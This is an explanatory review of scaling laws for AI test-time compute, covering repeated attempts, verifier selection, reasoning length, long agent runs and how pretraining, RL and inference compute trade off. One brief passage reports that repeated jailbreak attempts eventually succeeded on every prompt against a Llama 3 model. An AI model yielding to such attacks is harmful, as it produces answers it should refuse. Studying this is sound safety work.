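At published scales, RL mainly makes models more reliable, and it extends what they can do in practice on tasks where they seldom succeeded before. It is less clear how far this holds for the largest models. Meta reports that Muse Spark's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training tasks both kept rising during RL, and takes this as a sign that the model's attempts did not become less varied. But 16 tries are too few to confirm this, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed far more to overtake the RL-trained ones.

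## How results grow with compute spent while answering

A trained model can do better with more compute per task, whether through repeated attempts, a search guided by a scorer, longer reasoning or several agents working together. This compute adds to the cost of every task, whereas training is paid for once.

### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its tries and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The problem's coverage, the probability that at least one try succeeds, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5%, ten tries give a coverage of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and a hundred give about 99.4%.

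A test averages over easy and hard problems, and the average grows much more slowly. Here are four invented problems:

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| p = 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 100% |
| p = 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| p = 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Average | 13.9% | 36.4% | 60.9% | 84.7% |

Each problem goes from almost never solved to almost always solved over about a hundredfold increase in compute. But the average success rate rises by 22 to 25 points with every tenfold increase, because success rates on harder problems start to rise just as those on easier ones level off.

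In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured such curves with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in 250. For most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly as a power law, a × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. The fit was looser than for pretraining laws, and especially poor for one model on formal proofs. Repeated attempts also help only if the model has some relevant ability. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

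A power law is puzzling here, because the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to the spread of difficulty. In the simplest case, the success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average failure rate after k tries is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

If problems' success rates per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, nine attempts at each problem leave 10% of them unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, although each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially. The decline is slower if more problems have success rates near zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the negative log of coverage falls as k^(−b) for a large number of attempts k only if the density of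 problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0. With b = 0.5, cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts.

The theory also explains an exception in a study of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give answers it should refuse. One Llama 3 model's resistance to repeated attempts fell faster than any power law would. Attackers succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average decline.

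Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also use the theory to forecast, by estimating the distribution of single-try success rates from a modest number of attempts and calculating the rest of the curve. On synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less compute than extending the curve directly. The method still has to assume a shape for the part of the distribution that matters most, the very low success rates, because a problem that the model solves once in 100,000 tries will usually look the same after 1,000 tries as one that it can never solve.

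### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. Tests can check a program and a proof checker can check a formal proof, but many tasks have no such tool. Brown and colleagues gave a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters a set of mathematics problems and increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tested methods for picking one answer per problem without knowing the solution. The method that improved most with the extra attempts went from 40.5% of problems correct to 41.4%.

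One of those methods was majority voting, which picks the most common answer. If a model reaches the right answer on 20% of tries and a particular wrong answer on 30%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Using a trained scorer to choose among many answers can work better than taking a vote. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, reports that the model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem. A vote among 64 answers raised this to 83%, and a trained scorer choosing among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. At that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a related model could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the submissions using public tests, tests the model wrote and a trained scorer, compared with the 156 it would have scored if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000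 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold medal threshold.

A scorer can also guide the search before an answer is complete. A process reward model grades the individual steps of a solution, so a program can drop weak attempts early and spend the compute on better ones, but the model has to be trained separately. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) avoids this training by counting words such as "Wait" and treating their frequent use as a sign that further reasoning is no longer productive. By voting early and pruning attempts, it matched the overall accuracy of a full 32-way vote across six models and four tests.

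In revision, the model submits an answer, gets a response and tries again within the same run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They told the models either whether each submission was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three tests.

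Even the gains without feedback partly depend on knowing which answer is correct, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests. The drop was largest on the medical test HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct solutions.

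### Longer reasoning

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's announcement charted o1's accuracy on AIME math problems, which rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. This was accuracy on a single try, with no selection among multiple answers.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, by Toby Ord, argues that many people were excited by such charts because they misread them. The horizontal axis makes each tenfold increase in cost look like one equal step. Suppose, for example, that a model answers half of all questions correctly at a cost of one cent each, and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase:

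| Cost per question | $0.01 | $0.10 | $1 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.02 | $0.17 | $1.43 | $12.50 |
| Cost of each additional correct answer | – | $0.90 | $9 | $90 |

Ninety dollars may be cheap for a new mathematical result and absurd for a customer service query.

The name of a model's reasoning setting is a poor guide to how much compute it uses. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems whose state changes, found that similarly named effort settings often used very different numbers of tokens in different model families. More reasoning consistently raised average scores, with diminishing returns. But individual responses with longer reasoning were not always more likely to be right. Of two tasks where reasoning length and accuracy were strongly associated overall, only one still showed a pronounced association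 when individual responses were compared.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) explains why the formula for repeated attempts can fail to predict the effect of longer reasoning. The formula treats every extra block of tokens as another try, but an unfinished chain of reasoning may already contain a workable strategy and need only more tokens to carry it out. If a proof takes 30,000 tokens to write, a model limited to 20,000 will fail on every fresh attempt, and the formula will predict that more compute is useless. But another 10,000 tokens on the same attempt might finish the proof.

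### Larger problems

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with problem size in five small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models did four simple tasks, with n ranging from 2 to 500: adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets match, finding whether a string of n digits has an even number of ones, and looking up an item in a list of n.

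Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with n towards a floor, such as the 50% that guessing gives on a yes-or-no question:

p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the accuracy on the smallest imaginable problem and p_∞ is the floor. The decay scale, ν, sets how large a problem the model can handle. On addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. ν grew as the 0.69 power of the parameter count, so doubling the model's size let it handle sums about 1.6 times as long.

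A constant risk of error at each step would produce this kind of curve. If the risk is ε, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−εn), so ν is about 1/ε. On this reading, the smallest model made an error on about 4% of additions and the largest on about 0.3%. Ignoring the floor, the smallest would add up 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time, and the largest about 76%. Solving problems ten times as long with the same accuracy would require either a tenth of the error rate or a way to find and repair errors.

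Larger models did not give shorter correct answers. On the lookup task, doubling the list made the answers 43% to 48% longer for models of every size. Laber and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other models or tasks, and the five models came from two base families, which could distort the comparison between sizes.

Current models also lose accuracy on longer problems, but more slowly than they would if errors at each step were independent. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests models on chains of linked programming problems, where they must work out how the running time of the whole chain grows with its input. A mistake about how much output one stage produces spoils the calculation for every later stage. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 68.8% on one stage to 35.0% on ten. If it had independently succeeded at each stage 68.8% of the time, its accuracy on ten stages would have been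 about 2%. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% on one stage to 3.8% on two, where it almost always failed because it ran out of its allotted budget.

### Past the lengths used in training

RL teaches a model to reason within a limit, for example 100,000 tokens per attempt. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the compute per task used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls the second ability compute extrapolation. It matters for forecasting because it lets a developer get results from attempts that use more compute than any attempt in training.

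Tillman sets the definition's boundary at N FLOP, where tasks that use at most N FLOP each account for 99% of all training compute. This prevents one unusual training task from moving the boundary. Two quantities then describe how far the ability extends.

The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that stops improving at 20 times N has a ceiling of 20×.

The slope is the measured gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted by f, a curve fitted to performance below N. At a larger compute C, it equals [measured performance − f(N)] / [f(C) − f(N)]. For example, if a model scores 60% at N and the curve predicts 70% at 10 times N, a measured score of 65% there gives a slope of 0.5, and a score of 70% gives a slope of 1. The slope will probably fall as compute increases further beyond N.

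Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not extrapolate in this way, and that companies began to master it only in the twelve months before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. AISI's tests on cybersecurity tasks fit that timing well. Until late 2025, many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so a larger token budget mostly raised the cost. AISI reported in March 2026 that since November 2025, recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

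The match in dates does not prove that the models were extrapolating. Companies do not publish how much compute their training tasks use, so the newer models may have trained on much longer tasks. Users get the same result either way, but the difference matters for forecasting because training on longer tasks costs developers more than relying on extrapolation.

### From 2.5 million to 50 million tokens

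McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and added results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks. When the text grew too long for a model, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table shows how much the average score rose above the score at the top of the budget range that published evaluations normally use:

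| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance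 by running code.

About 8% of the short cybersecurity tasks in AISI's suite were solved only when models had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A longer exercise, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also calculated time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. For one recent model, the horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14 over the same range. Using twenty times as many tokens therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long. If that relationship held at larger token budgets, making the horizon ten times as long would take about 35 to 47 times as many tokens. Ord's warning about straight lines on a logarithmic axis applies here too, because each additional token adds less to the horizon.

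A task ten times as large takes a person ten times as long, so some of the extra cost comes from the size of the task rather than from diminishing returns. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two effects. It predicts that a model's cost will rise in proportion to the length of the task at first, as a human's does, and then much faster as the model nears the limit of its ability. For more capable models, cost would stay proportional up to longer tasks.

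AISI's data allow a partial check. For 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about 5 to 10 times as many. AISI's round figures rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Getting one particular model to 80% reliability on longer tasks takes far more tokens than the fewest used by any agent, as the horizons show.

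Newer models gained more from large budgets. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. With a trend 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months, although the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

The 14-hour figure deserves some caution. In May 2026, AISI said that its longer estimates rested on only six tasks of eight hours or more. It had kept the 2.5-million-token cap partly because models without the cap solved so many tasks that their time horizons could not be calculated.

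McFadyen and colleagues also looked at where the newer models' gains came from. On all six sets of tasks they compared, newer models could solve more of the tasks, where a task counted only if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models also solved those tasks more reliably on every set except HealthBench, and they used significantly fewer tokens on four of the six. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

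### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, measures improvement during much longer runs. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, which take human experts an average of 57 hours. An agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns scores or other feedback. ByteDance recorded each agent's best score so far and averaged it over all the tasks:

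| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 30.4 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 32.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 37.4 |

For each of five models, the averages closely followed the saturating S-curve already familiar from pass rates, with elapsed time in place of compute:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

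ByteDance derives this curve from a simple theory. A task consists of many small pieces, and finishing one makes related ones easier. The rate of progress therefore depends on both the finished share, x, and the unfinished share, 1 − x, so dx/d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x), where t is time. The solution to this equation is the S-curve. The theory uses log time because it also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching an agent has to do.

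The curve's good fit is only weak evidence for the theory, since three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well. The typical error was 0.39 points for ByteDance's curve and 0.40 for the others, compared with 0.72 for a straight line. ByteDance also predicted the last five and a half hours from the first six and a half, with a typical error of less than one point. But scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth and twelfth hours, so a forecast of no change would also have been fairly close. The curve continued to fit in longer runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks.

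As with repeated attempts, the smooth curve comes from averaging. In one run, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score noticeably, and the score climbed from 42.8 to 67.0 in a few large jumps. According to the paper, the law is likely to fail where tasks have severe bottlenecks or differ too much in how quickly agents progress on them.

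ByteDance also reports that learning speed, the points gained in the first two hours, doubles about every three months. It measured this on 18 tasks where all the models began with similar scores. Between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the gain grew about eightfold. The doubling can't continue for long because the scale ends at 100. ByteDance also measures the gain over a fixed time rather than a fixed amount of compute, so a model that writes more tokens per hour gets more compute in the same two hours.

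### One long run, several short ones or a team

A user with a fixed token budget can spend it on one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting the ten as successful if any one succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs scored higher on average on every test. The advantage was 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 3 to 6 on the mathematics and software tests. At smaller budgets, the single run did better. On SWE-Bench Pro, the short runs did better only once the total budget reached about 23 million tokens, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress.

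Newer models benefited less from splitting compute across several runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten runs than with one, though 12 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. Most of the advantage of splitting is also lost when there is no way to tell which run succeeded.

EdgeBench found a clearer advantage for a single long run. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 on 17 tasks after 12 continuous hours, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. The continuous run could build on its earlier work instead of starting over every two hours. A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, a version with a million-token window scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours than one limited to 200,000 tokens, even though both could save notes in files.

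Agents in a team can share their findings, so restarts are a poor model of what a team can do. Fewer curves have been published for teams than for the other methods. Tillman expects developers to improve compute extrapolation partly by training models to work in larger teams, which would make the number of agents another quantity to scale. But unlike agents making separate attempts, agents in a team use tokens to read one another's work and must sometimes wait for others to finish earlier steps. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times faster than one agent could.

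### Scores as curves

GLM-5.1 scored 37.4 points on EdgeBench after 12 hours, slightly more than GPT-5.5 scored after two. Without the running times, these scores would wrongly rank GLM-5.1 above GPT-5.5. If a model's score is still rising when it is measured, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

AISI therefore recommends plotting performance against compute. McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should state whether a model could resubmit, what feedback it got and how it divided its budget, and should compare generations of models over the same wide range of compute. Keeping the same compute cap for years produces a consistent series, but the cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers newer models' scores the most. The measured trend can therefore understate progress even though every score is accurate.

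Comparisons between AI agents and people also depend on how much each spends. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), a METR research note, draws curves of score against spending for both. The agents' curve levels off at lower spending, which the note describes as accurate for most tasks today. An agent could therefore outscore an expert when each has $10 to spend but score lower when each has $10,000.

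Large budgets are expensive to test, and AISI lists as an open question whether evaluators can predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs. The forecasts for repeated attempts and for EdgeBench are early efforts to do this. Both can predict averages over many tasks, but not whether a model will solve a particular problem that it has failed every time so far.

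## How pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute trade against one another

The Chinchilla optimum leaves out the compute used to run a model after training. Once a developer counts that too, a smaller model trained for longer can reach the same loss with less total compute.

### The cheapest model to own

Over its lifetime, a model uses about this many FLOP:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_use

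D_use is the number of tokens the model processes for its users. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) fixed the loss a developer wants and searched for the N and D that minimise this total. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can cut lifetime compute by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which cuts lifetime compute by 28%.

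Meta went much further with Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this as trading training compute for efficiency in use. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives such a model a loss of 2.02. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens. The table compares their total compute, in units of 10²³ FLOP:

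| | Training only | After 1 trillion tokens of use | After 10 trillion | After 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 23 |
| 34 billion parameters, 640 billion tokens | 1.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 69 |

The small model takes 5.5 times as much compute to train as the large one, but after about 11 trillion tokens of use it has used less compute in total. At 100 billion tokens a day, that takes less than four months.

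The real break-even point probably comes later, because the formula underestimates the loss from very long training runs. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict.

Counting in dollars lowers the break-even point, because generation leaves much of a chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 1% of their peak speed in generation and 50% in training. At those rates, an operation takes 50 times as much hardware time in generation as in training, and Llama 3 8B would break even after about 230 billion generated tokens.

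### A larger model or more attempts

The compute saved by using a small model can also be used for extra attempts at each question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the first careful comparison at equal FLOP in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They gave extra test-time compute to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared it with a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition mathematics questions.

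With the same training text, a model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much per generated token. To spend the same total, the small model can multiply its test-time compute by:

M + 3 × (M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime divided by the number of tokens in pretraining. The 3 appears because a training token costs three times as much as a generated one. For M = 14, the allowance depends heavily on R:

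| R | 0.16 | 0.79 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute for the small model | 258× | 63× | 16× |

The small model used its test-time compute to revise its answers or to run a search guided by a scorer. When R was low, it beat the larger model on easy and medium questions and on some hard ones. When R was high, it beat the larger model only on easy questions. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute barely helped, and the larger model was a better use of compute.

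Parts of the set-up favoured the small model. The larger model gave one answer to each question, with no extra test-time compute. It also trained on the same amount of text as the small one, although the best split of training compute between model size and data would have given it more. Snell and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty using 2,048 attempts at each, and didn't count the compute those attempts used.

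*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a Llama model with 3 billion parameters used a well-chosen test-time method to beat one with 405 billion on two mathematics tests. Small models needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer FLOP than the large ones they beat, counting both pretraining and answering. The large models again answered without any search, so the result shows how much of a model's ability goes unused in a single answer, but it is weaker evidence about which model is better when both can search.

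### Choosing the training run and the number of attempts together

These comparisons took the models as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model that they know will make many attempts. They added a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here k is the number of attempts at each question, and L is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Training compute (6ND) and answering compute (2Nk per token of answer length) have separate budgets, so halving the model's size, N, doubles both the amount of training text, D, and the number of attempts that the budgets allow.

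They fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The best models were far smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends and trained on far more tokens per parameter. The table compares two real models with equal budgets on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage:

| | Overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
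| Training tokens per parameter | about 3,100 | about 21 |
| Attempts per question | 27 | 2 |
| Questions solved at least once | 49.9% | 27.3% |

An overtrained model performed best on all eight tasks. Fine-tuning the models reduced the recommended amount of overtraining, but the recommended number of training tokens per parameter remained above Chinchilla's ratio.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models, because Roberts and colleagues tested tiny models on simple tasks. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which favours the model that makes the most attempts. When there is no way to tell which attempt is right, a larger model that is more often right the first time looks better.

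Their two budgets are also separate, so the law doesn't specify how to divide a single compute budget between training and answering. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a rule for this in a simple linear model. Under the rule, a developer adds training until the next unit of compute would reduce error equally in either use. If more training also makes each further attempt more valuable, training should get more compute than the rule assigns it.

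### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

RL competes with pretraining for training compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in chess, where it was practical to vary both. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, then fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play. In RL, the models solved chess puzzles and were rewarded only if every move was right.

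Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, their results fit this law:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C_RL, L is the pretraining loss, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The law is a straight line in log compute because most of the runs ended before the S-curve for RL began to level off.

The function f gives the pass rate at the reference compute. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to have higher pass rates after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest reference compute and 0.99 at the largest. Pretraining loss predicted results after heavy RL better than it predicted results before any RL.

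The function g, the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute, rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84), and model size had a weaker effect. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 20% at the reference compute and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while another, pretrained on more text, starts at 30% and gains 8. With 100 times as much RL compute, they reach 30% and 46%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 16. Pretraining and RL are therefore partly complements, since less pretraining also reduces the gain from RL.

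RL's best share of the budget increased as the budget grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues then used the fitted law to simulate budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP. RL's best share was about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the number given by Chinchilla's rule.

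Those shares apply when a model gets one try at each puzzle. With 16 tries, RL added little for all but the smallest model, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer whose users will run many attempts and check them should therefore put less compute into RL than one whose users want a single answer.

Shen and colleagues found the same two relationships in a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text and saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They did not test the best split for that model. Frontier training runs are also about 100,000 times larger than the biggest simulated budget, so the 28% figure is weak evidence for how OpenAI or Anthropic should split their compute.

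A theoretical model gives a different trend. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) calculated the best way to split compute between pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on labelled steps, and RL that rewards only fully correct sequences. Pretraining always took the largest share, while RL's share rose with the budget and then fell. RL learns slowly at first in this model, because a learner that gets each of six steps right 60% of the time earns a reward on only 5% of its attempts. Fine-tuning gets the learner past this stage, and longer fine-tuning also improves the final result. The chess study kept fine-tuning fixed, so it could not have shown that moving some of RL's compute to fine-tuning would help. But this model consists of single-layer networks, so it is better evidence that RL's share can start to fall as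 budgets grow than of the budget at which that would happen.

Developers also have to divide the RL budget itself. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) found no fixed rule for choosing among a larger model, longer training, more attempts and better scoring. The best choice depended on the model, the budget, the reward system and the test.

### Ord's estimate of what RL compute is worth

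The best-known attempt to compare RL with test-time compute in frontier models is Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Ord starts from the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which both show AIME scores over a hundredfold range of compute. Using a hundred times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

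Ord concludes that the RL line is half as steep as the test-time line, so RL compute would have to grow 10,000 times to match a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. (Taken literally, 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute implies about 4,300 times.) A later OpenAI chart supports the 10,000 figure, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000 times across o1 and o3.

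Charts of score against tokens provide another check on Ord's rule. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's scores, as the rule predicts. This comparison mostly isolates the effect of RL, because the two models have almost the same pretraining loss. Ord finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, but has to assume that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3.

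Ord cites two older estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. Combined with the rule for RL, these estimates imply that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step between successive GPT models up to GPT-4.

RL was still a bargain in 2024 and 2025 because it started so small. The table takes pretraining compute as 1:

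| RL compute | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase | – | 1.09× | 1.8× | 5.5× | 9.2× |

By Ord's rule, each step in the table has the same effect as tripling test-time compute. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes only 9% more training compute, but going from 10 to 100 takes nine times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the middle column by July 2025.

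Ord also argues that most of RL's benefit comes from letting models reason for longer. Anthropic's first reasoning model could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than its predecessor's, but at equal length it was only slightly better. Users pay for the longer reasoning on every query, so a developer cannot spread the cost over more customers. Ord concludes that cheap RL scaling was nearly over in late 2025 and that further gains from compute would come mainly from spending more each time a model is used.

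### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the evidence is thin. The evidence consists of slopes read off a few points, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. Ord has since found a version with relative figures, which confirms the hundredfold range. But the RL slopes still come from one company and one competition, and outsiders can't check the slopes at other companies.

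RL methods also improve. Epoch AI points out that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of standard GRPO. If OpenAI doubled its slope, scaling RL compute would improve performance as much as scaling test-time compute by the same factor, and the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. Those experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so they show how sensitive the estimate is to the slope but don't provide a better estimate.

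A commenter on Ord's original post, *How well does RL scale*, helped to identify a possible cause of the shallow slope. Ord had suggested that RL scales badly because each attempt provides so little information. The commenter replied that a constant inefficiency shifts the line sideways without making it less steep. The slope could be shallow because attempts get longer during RL. In DeepSeek's R1 work, they grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more updates, which halves the slope. Developers could limit this by controlling the length of attempts. The commenter guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, rather than a million times.

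The slope may also depend on the base model. Ord's best data come from o1 and o3, whose pretraining loss was no better than GPT-4o's. If the chess result holds for language models, RL on the better-pretrained models of 2026 should bring larger gains. Ord also treated pretraining as stalled, but pretraining loss fell during 2026.

The most important objection is that an exchange rate only makes sense for tasks that either kind of compute can solve. Another commenter asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model if it had a hundred times more test-time compute. It almost certainly couldn't, because a model without RL stops benefiting from extra tokens much sooner. RL raises the level at which the test-time curve flattens, and no amount of test-time compute lets a model without RL solve tasks above its own, lower level. A further reply argues that some skills can only be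 learned in RL environments, so RL could take most of a developer's compute even if it were a poor way to improve the skills that pretraining also teaches.

Ord accepts that RL makes long reasoning useful, but answers that somebody still has to pay for the reasoning. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and Ord doubts that they would ever pay more than $10 to $30, far short of the thousandfold increase that a GPT-sized step would need. The commenter expects customers to pay much more for models that can finish longer and more valuable tasks. Ord allows that this may happen in areas such as coding, where projects are expensive when people do them.

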